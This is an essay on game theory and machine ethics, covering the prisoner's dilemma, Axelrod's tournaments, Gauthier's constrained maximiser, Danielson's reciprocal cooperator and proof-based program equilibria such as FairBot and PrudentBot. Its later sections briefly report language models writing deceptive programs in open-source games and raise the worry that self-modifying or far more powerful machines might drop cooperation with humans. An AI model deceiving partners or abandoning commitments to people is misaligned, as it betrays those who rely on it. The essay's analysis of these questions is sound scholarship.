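# Game-theoretic cooperation as a basis for machine ethics and machine motivation

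## The games, and the idea that morality solves problems of cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of an agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Philosophers have applied it to promises, fairness and social rules since the 1950s, and since the 1980s some of them, along with artificial intelligence researchers, have applied it to machines. They ask what a machine should do when its goals interact with those of people or other machines, and why it would do that when it could gain by not doing so. The first question belongs to machine ethics, the field that works out which moral standards a decision-making machine should follow and how engineers could build them in. The answer to the second depends on the machine's motivational system, the part of an agent that determines what it wants and how strongly, as distinct from the part that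 works out how to get it.

### Three small games

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, by that agent's own goals. The goals need not be selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual numbers the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
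|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

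The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects freedom for testifying against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would like two caps best of all. Each can hand over a cap or keep it. Each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than not. Any exchange of goods that no court enforces has roughly this structure, which helps explain why the philosopher David Gauthier and others thought the game was relevant to the nature of morality.

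A small change in the payoffs changes the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who lose track of each other while after a stag. Each can carry on with the plan or settle for a hare. If half a stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting alone for a stag 0, then hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares apart. Neither hunter gains by cheating the other, but each needs assurance that the other will keep to the plan. A hunter who gives the partner an even chance of turning up expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. The stag is the better bet only if the hunter is more than 75 per cent sure of the partner.

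In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the lowest two swapped, so a crash gives both drivers 0 and a driver who swerves alone gets 1. Each driver's best reply is to swerve if the other keeps going and to keep going if the other swerves. The game therefore has two equilibria, each with a winner and a loser, and each driver would like to be the one who visibly cannot turn the wheel. Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are both mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

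### When the same players meet again

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded a pair of colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The colleagues sometimes cooperated, although the Nash equilibrium is to defect in every round. John Nash sent comments on a draft of the write-up, in which he described a strategy that game theorists call GRIM, where a player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. Nash observed that GRIM is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

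How patient must a player be for this to work? The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent values the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. (The sums come out the same if δ is the chance that there will be another round at all.) Against a partner who plays GRIM, cooperating in every round brings

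3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings 5 once. The partner then defects for ever, the best reply to which is to defect as well and take 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for defecting and the payoff under punishment. Defecting later does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3.

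The threshold can vary widely with the payoffs. If the prize for a single betrayal rises from 5 to 101, the discount factor must be at least 0.98. If the prize stays at 5 but the cheat still gets 2.9 a round after the partner stops cooperating, the threshold is about 0.95. If the cheat gets 3 or more, no discount factor below 1 can sustain cooperation. The argument also assumes that the partner notices the defection and that nobody knows which round is the last. If the players know, they both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the future either, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, though real people mostly ignore it until the final few rounds.

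Lasting cooperation is possible when the discount factor is above 0.5, but so are other outcomes. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any discount factor, because neither gains by cooperating alone. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that for any fraction of rounds between none and all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in exactly that fraction. This is because the threat of permanent defection can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each player better off than the punishment would.

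An equilibrium of the repeated dilemma can be lopsided. Suppose Row defects while Column cooperates in odd rounds, both cooperate in even rounds, and any departure from this pattern brings permanent mutual defection. Row averages 4 per round and Column 1.5. Column is being exploited, but still gets more than the 1 per round from mutual defection, and at a discount factor of 0.9 neither player gains by breaking the pattern. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that the repeated dilemma has several efficient equilibria that favour different players, so two players who each hold out for their own, with GRIM as the threat, can end up defecting against each other forever.

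Theory does not single out a best strategy either, because how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of computer programs that played the repeated dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, won the first tournament and then the second, whose entrants all knew the results of the first. Many readers took this as close to a proof that being nice, firm and forgiving works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious and cites later work in which Amnon Rapoport and colleagues re-ran the programs from the first tournament in small groups, with a final among the group winners. Two programs that had originally finished second and sixth then did considerably better than tit for tat.

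### Two meanings of "cooperative"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) reserves the name "cooperative game theory" for the branch that allows binding agreements, enforced by some outside authority, and studies which coalitions form. None of the above is cooperative game theory in this strict sense. If Bill and Rose could sign an enforceable contract, their dilemma would disappear, but other questions would arise. For example, if any two of three firms can together win a job worth 100, two of them might agree to take 50 each. The third could then offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and the firm left out could make a better offer still. Any division can be upset by a better offer. Cooperative game theory studies such problems, and how to split the gains from an agreement that everyone will keep.

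Noncooperative game theory assumes that nothing enforces agreements. Despite its name, it is therefore the branch that explains how cooperation arises among agents who are free to defect. Its best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Most proposals to base machine ethics on "cooperation" draw on this branch, though some also use bargaining theory to define a fair agreement.

### Moral rules as solutions

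The proposals share the premise that moral rules solve problems of cooperation. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an early version in 1977. Two soldiers man mortars in a mountain pass as the enemy advances. If both stay, they hold the pass but almost surely suffer injuries. If both run, the enemy overtakes and captures them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. Each does better by running, whatever the other does, so the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stay doesn't help, because a promise alone doesn't bind them. They need something that keeps them at their mortars, and Ullmann-Margalit suggested that moral norms do this through a commitment to keeping promises and a readiness to punish those who break them.

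The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the same idea into a definition. In *Morality*, an essay on the history of his field, Haidt (2008) urged psychologists to study morality as what binds cooperative groups together and suppresses selfishness within them. By 2012 he was defining moral systems by their function, which is "to suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". This definition doesn't specify which rules are moral. A taboo, a court or a feeling of shame counts if it serves this function. That makes the definition attractive for machine ethics, because a machine without shame or a childhood could still, in principle, have something that serves the same function.

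The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry made the premise more specific and tested it. His theory, "morality as cooperation", holds that each of the many problems of cooperation has its own kind of moral rule. Conditional reciprocity solves the prisoner's dilemma. Loyalty to a group solves coordination problems, in which people gain by acting alike but are unsure how to do so. Fair division solves bargaining problems, and rules of possession, bravery and deference settle conflicts without an all-out fight. Evolutionary biology explains care for relatives, since a gene can spread by causing its carriers to help relatives who carry copies of it. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good.

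Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, using a standard sample of 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. This produced 962 observations, and 961 of them presented the behaviour as good.

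| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies, out of 60, where the coders found it praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

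The only exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

This is good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit, though it is weaker than the figure of 961 out of 962 suggests. The coders' instructions allowed the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" to count as praise, which makes a positive score easy to get. Before the discussions, agreement between the two sets of codes was only moderate, and on fair division it was poor, mainly because the third reader had counted generosity in general. Excluding general generosity probably also explains part of the low figure of nine societies for fair division. Still, fair division has the least support of the seven values, which is a little awkward for machine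 ethics because the field relies heavily on it. The sources also did not let the coders measure how strongly a society held each value, or which value won when two of them clashed. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. A designer who wanted to give a machine these seven values would have to get the ranking from another source.

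The commentators invited by the journal raised different objections. Paul Bloom pointed out that to show that morality is cooperation, one must also show that people do not moralise other things. But they plainly do, since they care what happens to corpses and condemn sexual acts that have no evident bearing on anyone's cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added that some moral rules prevent mutual benefit, such as the ban on selling kidneys. They also cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to split them equally. People agree that fairness is good, but they favour the version that earns them more. The reply to the critics conceded that it remains to be seen whether the theory can explain all moral phenomena, especially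 sexual morality. The study therefore supports the claim that cooperation is a large part of morality, but leaves open whether it is all of it.

### From what morality does to what one ought to do

Even if the theory were entirely right about human beings, it would explain why people praise reciprocity without showing that anyone ought to reciprocate. Philosophers, usually citing David Hume, call this the is-ought gap. A description of how things are does not by itself establish how anyone ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly distinguishes using game theory to explain moral practices from using it to justify them.

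Enthusiasts tend to move from claims about what people think is moral to claims about what is moral. In his 2016 chapter *Morality as Cooperation*, Curry concluded that the study of morality is "simply another branch of science". A popular summary of the 60-society work, published by ProSocial World (2018), says that everyone agrees that cooperating is the right thing to do. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that cooperating is right, because people have agreed on some terrible things.

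Apart from Hume, the games also give a reason for caution. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that when enough members of a group are willing to punish offenders, cooperation can become stable, but so can nearly any other norm, including useless and cruel ones. A norm's stability is therefore no sign that it is good. Nor is cooperation, since cartels and gangs collude, which means they cooperate at the expense of others outside their agreement. Curry and colleagues argue that thieves who loyally rob a bank together do wrong because they sacrifice a larger form of cooperation to a smaller one. This answer helps only if it is already clear whose cooperation counts towards the larger form, which is disputed for people or animals with nothing to offer the rest.

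The theory of cooperation yields a rule for machines only with an added premise. A modest premise is that we, the designers, want machines that get along with us and with each other, and that the theory describes how such machines would behave. A more ambitious one is that a rational agent has its own reason to follow the rule. Philosophers have tried to show this of human beings since Plato, and Gregory Kavka named the effort the Reconciliation Project.

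*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke 2021) is a clear example of the modest kind. It considers delivery robots, cleaning robots and self-driving cars with different owners sharing crowded pavements and roads, and proposes that each should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if that fails. The argument relies on the stag hunt. A population of such robots does well where joint action gives everybody the best outcome, as Loke thinks it usually does with routes and parking spaces. He grants that a cooperative robot risks exploitation by a faulty or malicious one, and that cooperating may sometimes be ethical but leave the individual worse off. That loss is the central difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma, where a robot that follows the rule against a defector gets 0 and its owner has a strong reason to install different software.

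### Three reasons a machine might have

Three machines could cooperate with the same partner for years, look identical from outside, and have quite different reasons for it.

The first agent uses the discount factor to calculate that cooperation is in its interest. This is instrumental cooperation, in which the agent cooperates because doing so serves its other goals, and only while it does. The idea is convenient because nobody needs to give the machine any special values, but the machine has no reason to keep cooperating once its goals are better served by defecting. Thomas Hobbes raised this problem through a character he called the Foole, who holds that it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant once the other side has performed its part. An instrumental cooperator reasons as the Foole does, but over a longer time horizon, and it defects if the next round is the last or the gain from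 betrayal is large enough.

Committed cooperation comes from a fixed disposition that was worth adopting because others can detect it. Two agents who can each see that the other cooperates only with cooperators get 3 each in a single round, while two calculating agents get 1 each. This doesn't require future rounds, but the disposition must be visible and must hold at the moment of choice, when the partner has already committed itself and defecting would bring 5. Humans are bad at proving to each other that they have such a disposition, and a computer program that others can read may be better at it.

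The third machine cooperates intrinsically, meaning that it values cooperation, or other agents' payoffs, for its own sake. Suppose it adds the other player's payoff to its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to it, mutual defection 2, and each mixed outcome 5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Given its goals, this agent is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so strictly speaking it has not solved one. It will cooperate even with a partner who cannot punish it and whom it will never meet again, which neither the prospect of another round nor the wish for a good reputation could secure. But game theory does not explain how an agent comes to care in this way. Evolution and upbringing have made people care, unevenly. Somebody would have to build this concern into a machine and decide whose payoffs count.

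## 1984 to 1998: agents that gain by binding themselves to agreements

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod's tournaments were the first large trial of instrumental cooperation between programs. He invited academics and the wider public, including readers of hobbyist computer magazines, to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament. Each played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Matches lasted 200 rounds, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), and the program with the highest average score won.

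A fixed length gives programs a reason to defect near the end, so Axelrod changed the rules for the second tournament, which had 63 programs. He drew five match lengths at random, as if each move had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, and did not tell the entrants the lengths. In the earlier formula, this is a discount factor of about 0.997, far above the 0.5 needed for cooperation.

Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both times without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can at best draw a match and can lose by at most 5 points. Against a program that always defects, it scores 199 over 200 rounds and its opponent scores 204, but two copies of tit for tat score 600 each. It won by earning 3 points a round with many partners while losing very little to the rest. Axelrod attributed its success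 to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it was not designed to beat its partner, and it was simple enough for others to understand.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this was luck and how much depended on who entered. They restored the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31 per cent. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth, and its code contained a bug, a counter that was never set to zero.

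The field suited tit for tat because, after its first win, many entrants wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to the field, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. When they combined the old entries with 209 newer strategies, tit for tat did not make the top sixteen. Researchers had trained most of the leading programs by machine learning, and these programs cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker opponents.

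Noise does more damage. Suppose two copies of tit for tat are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Another accident may restore cooperation or lock both into mutual defection. Over a long enough match the average falls to 2.25, however rare the accidents are. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being flipped, cooperation across the 63 programs fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average. Borufsen's program, which has routines for escaping such cycles of retaliation, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The entrants might have written more forgiving programs had they known about the noise, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

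Anyone who wants to base a machine's ethics on tit for tat therefore has to know something about the other agents it will meet. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, by the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson, draws a broader conclusion, in line with the folk theorem, that tit for tat is only one of infinitely many feasible norms. Danielson's older objection was that tit for tat cooperates because cooperation benefits it later, so it never gives anything up. If morality is supposed to restrain self-interest, the proper test is a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where cooperating brings no later benefit.

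### A disposition that others can see

David Gauthier had already proposed a way to pass that test in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was a contractarian, someone who holds that moral rules are those that self-interested people would have reason to agree on. His question was why such people would keep the agreement once they had it. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, takes whatever action brings the highest payoff at the time, and so breaks agreements when that pays. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep them too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward one. (Gauthier had a bargaining rule for what counts as fair.)

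Gauthier asked whether it is better to be a straightforward maximiser or a constrained one. If dispositions were perfectly visible, it would be better to be constrained, because constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody would cooperate with straightforward ones. If dispositions were invisible, a straightforward maximiser could pass for a constrained one and take the gains. Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning that others can identify their dispositions more often than by guessing, but not always.

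He made this precise with three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to see through it, and is exploited.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

His payoffs were 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Everyone can count on 1/3 when nothing comes of a meeting. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 if it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. It loses 1/3 if a straightforward maximiser takes it in, which has probability (1 − r)q. Its expected payoff is

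1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it meets a constrained one and fools it, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Collecting the terms in q gives rp > (1 + r)q, and so

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained (r = 0.5), p must be more than three times q. Take p = 0.6. With q = 0.1, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.42 and the straightforward one 0.37. With q = 0.3, the figures are 0.38 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better. The condition is slightly easier to meet with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the loss from being exploited is smaller relative to the gains from cooperation. It becomes p/q > 1.5 + 1/(2r), or 2.5 when r is one half.

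How high Gauthier's ratio must be depends heavily on r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population. It has to exceed only 2 if almost everyone is one, but 11 if one in ten is, and 101 if one in a hundred is. So the argument gives people who already live among the trustworthy a reason to remain trustworthy, but little reason to be the first honest agent in a population of cheats.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repaired some details, such as the possibility of accidental exploitation, and then attacked the argument at this point. He held that it works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats r as a fact about the world, but if everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices, and they all face the same problem. A population of straightforward maximisers is then stable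 too, because nobody gains by being the only one to change.

A second dispute is over why an agent should not defect once the partner has already cooperated. Gauthier answered that if it was rational to adopt the disposition to cooperate, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers were unpersuaded. Derek Parfit described a man who, threatened by a robber, takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence may still be irrational. By the same reasoning, becoming a constrained maximiser might benefit an agent even though each act of restraint is a mistake.

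This is a serious problem for humans, because we cannot choose a disposition and then lose the ability to reconsider it. For a machine it is partly an engineering problem, since a designer can write the disposition into the program, which will follow it whether or not philosophers regard the act as rational. It is harder to guarantee that a machine able to change its own code will keep the disposition, or that others can see that it has.

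### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) wrote Gauthier's agents, and some rivals of his own, as programs and ran them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. His programs were transparent to one another, whereas Gauthier's people were translucent. He wrote them in Prolog, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and then checks whether something follows from them. This suits transparent players because a program can work out what another's rules imply about its move and use the result to choose its own.

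The argument mainly uses four kinds of player. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector, which represents Gauthier's straightforward maximiser, always defects. A conditional cooperator, which represents the constrained maximiser, cooperates with those who will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson invented, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against everyone else.

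A conditional cooperator chooses its move by running the other program to see what it would do. If the other program is also a conditional cooperator, it has to run the first one, which runs the other again, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

The German legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) examined this problem in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* by sorting rules by how many steps of reflection they contain. "Cooperate" and "defect" involve none. Four possible rules respond to the other player's act, including Gauthier's. Sixteen respond to the other player's rule for responding to acts, including the reciprocal cooperator, and the next level has 65,536. Philipps thought two conditional cooperators could solve the problem fairly easily, because one can safely go first and the other will follow. It is harder for two reciprocal cooperators, because whichever one cooperates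 first, without waiting for the other, looks like an unconditional cooperator and invites exploitation.

Danielson avoided the need to calculate the other program's move by letting a program cooperate with one that follows the same principle. Philipps proposed a broader default, under which two players cooperate if they follow the same rule and it does not settle what they should do. He acknowledged that members of a profession protect one another on this principle, and that crooks also have some honour.

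With this default in place, the rules fix what happens in every pairing. Under the standard payoffs, the player named on the left gets:

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
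| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Danielson reported that his moral robots did better than their amoral competitors, and the table shows why this is expected in the prisoner's dilemma. It also shows that the reciprocal cooperator does best among the moral robots. The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the conditional cooperator, and it does better against unconditional cooperators. It never does worse than the unconditional defector either, and it does better against robots that cooperate conditionally. The averages assume that all four kinds are equally common, but these comparisons hold for any mixture.

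Chicken does not fit this pattern, because the best reply to a defector is to give way. A successful program gives way to tough opponents and is tough with those that give way. Philipps called this type the bully and concluded that Chicken leaves fewer ways to be both moral and rational. He suggested that legislators may have more reason to interfere in situations like it. One of his examples was two farmers behind a dike that needs work before a storm tide, each hoping the other will do it.

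### A moral monster?

The reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators because restraint towards them earns it nothing. It gives up the payoff of 5 when dealing with a conditional cooperator, which would defect in response to any attempt to take it. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate anyway, so the reciprocal cooperator takes the 5. Philipps compares it to a merchant who charges a fair price only if the customer bargains for it, while a conditional cooperator charges everyone the fair price. Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a moral monster, and Danielson used the phrase, with a question mark, as a chapter title.

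His defence was that tolerating unconditional cooperators also has victims. Where there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators do just as well as conditional ones, so nothing keeps their numbers down. If a few defectors arrive when a share u of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest conditionally, each defector averages 5u + (1 − u), or 1 + 4u, while the residents average 3. Once u passes one half, defectors do better than everyone else. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional cooperators whom defectors would exploit. Gauthier compared this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields to get rid of the foxes.

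Philipps argued that the same reasoning, applied to people instead of rabbits, would recommend getting rid of asylum-seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their targets. He concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had plainly failed. He also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator was the more rational of the two. Its readiness to exploit others gives them good reason to distrust it, and bargaining over everything takes time. Department stores did very well by charging fixed prices, which spared customers from bargaining. Max Weber traced fixed pricing to religious scruple.

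A further difficulty is that a program that can read another's rule can also punish it for following that rule. A protector, for example, would treat everyone as a conditional cooperator does, except that it would defect against reciprocal cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator earns 2 more than a conditional one from each unconditional cooperator it meets, and 2 less from each protector. If protectors outnumber unconditional cooperators, reciprocal cooperators therefore earn less than conditional ones. But a protector gets only 1 from a reciprocal cooperator when it could have had 3, so somebody has to be willing to accept a lower score to protect others. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) returned to contests of this kind and again found that reciprocal cooperators exploited more tolerant ones and displaced constrained maximisers.

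Whether this behaviour counts against calling the reciprocal cooperator moral depends on what "moral" means. It does restrain itself in a single prisoner's dilemma, which is more than tit for tat does. But it exploits the one player that would never harm it, because that player would never harm it, and few people would call that moral. The behaviour still damages Gauthier's project, because Danielson reached it using Gauthier's own method of asking which disposition benefits an agent most. If the answer is a disposition that Gauthier regards as monstrous, then following self-interest one step further than he did leads away from morality.

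*Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, points to a passage near the book's end where Danielson attributes the agent's advantage to how it chooses its principles, rather than to the principles themselves or to its acts. The result is therefore less fixed than the table suggests, since a player that chooses well would change its principle when the population changed. Others would also find such a player harder to rely on.

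### Programs that read each other

Game theorists developed the idea of transparent programs separately. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites theoretical discussions by McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard version in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The prisoner's dilemma itself is unchanged, but mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs instead of moves.

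The simplest example cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. This is close to Danielson's default for programs with the same principle, and it shares a weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how it runs, would make the two programs defect against each other. Two companies that wrote cooperative programs independently would also end up defecting.

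One repair keeps the simulation but ensures that it ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the result passes back up the chain. With ε at 0.05, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects gets 5 from it one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so it gains little by exploiting it. The method is harder to use with three players, because each program then simulates two others. Every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the total grows exponentially.

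*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, offers another repair, based on proof. It studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable in that system, then the system can prove the statement itself.

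If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite loop, and their code need not match. A defector cannot exploit FairBot as long as the system proves only true statements. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs that can search only through proofs of limited length, as any real program must. The note on compatibility adds that a proof-based FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other.

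*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) compares a program that defects unless it can prove the other cooperates with one that cooperates unless it can prove the other defects. Counterintuitively, two copies of the first program cooperate, while two copies of the second, more trusting program defect against each other. This is because Löb's theorem applies to the statement "both defect" just as it does to "both cooperate", so each copy of the second program can prove that the other will defect.

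The problem of the moral monster remained. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also presents PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and exploits programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot is very nearly Danielson's reciprocal cooperator without the loop.

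Mutual transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game survives in the game of programs, since the players can submit programs that ignore each other. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. A folk theorem also applies here, so programs can sustain any feasible outcome, even a very lopsided one, that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent.

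For a long time only specialists could write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models wrote them. Each model submitted a program that played on its behalf and could read the opposing program first. Researchers can therefore test in machines the ability to read a partner's disposition, which Gauthier had to assume. The models wrote deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones.

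In these games, each model reveals a short program that binds it for one match. The model itself is a very large network of numbers, and nobody can yet read its dispositions from those numbers with much confidence. Even with short programs, a player needs assurance that the code it has read is the code that will run. In Gauthier's terms, p can be high and q low for the program while both remain uncertain for the model that wrote it.

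### Those with nothing to offer

Every agent discussed so far has had something its partner wanted. Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps agreements because this disposition attracts partners, but a being that can neither help nor harm others attracts none. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) applies mutual transparency to roughly this situation, in a game where one player divides a sum and the other has no power over the result. David Hume raised the problem in 1751, when he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us at all.

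Gauthier accepted that a morality tied to mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities, and he said so in writing. Critics such as Allen Buchanan took this as a refutation. We don't decide whether a severely disabled child may be mistreated by asking what the child can contribute, and a theory that requires this is presumably wrong about what morality is. The same question arises about people if machines become so much stronger than us that we have nothing to offer them.

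The objection is related to the one about the reciprocal cooperator, but it is more serious. An unconditional cooperator has something to give and could protect itself by making its cooperation conditional, but someone who can't contribute doesn't have that option.

Contractarians have answered in several ways. One reply is that the theory was never meant to cover everything. Gauthier left room for sympathy, and people who love a disabled child will care for the child whether or not an agreement requires it. This reply applies poorly to a machine whose only reason to be moral is the agreement. Another reply, developed by Christopher Morris, is that those who can't contribute may gain protection through those who can. If parents refuse to cooperate with anyone who harms their children, the children are safe. But their safety then depends on having a protector, and an orphan has as much claim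 to safety as anyone. A third reply treats protection as insurance, since any of us may become disabled, but this leaves out people who were never able to contribute.

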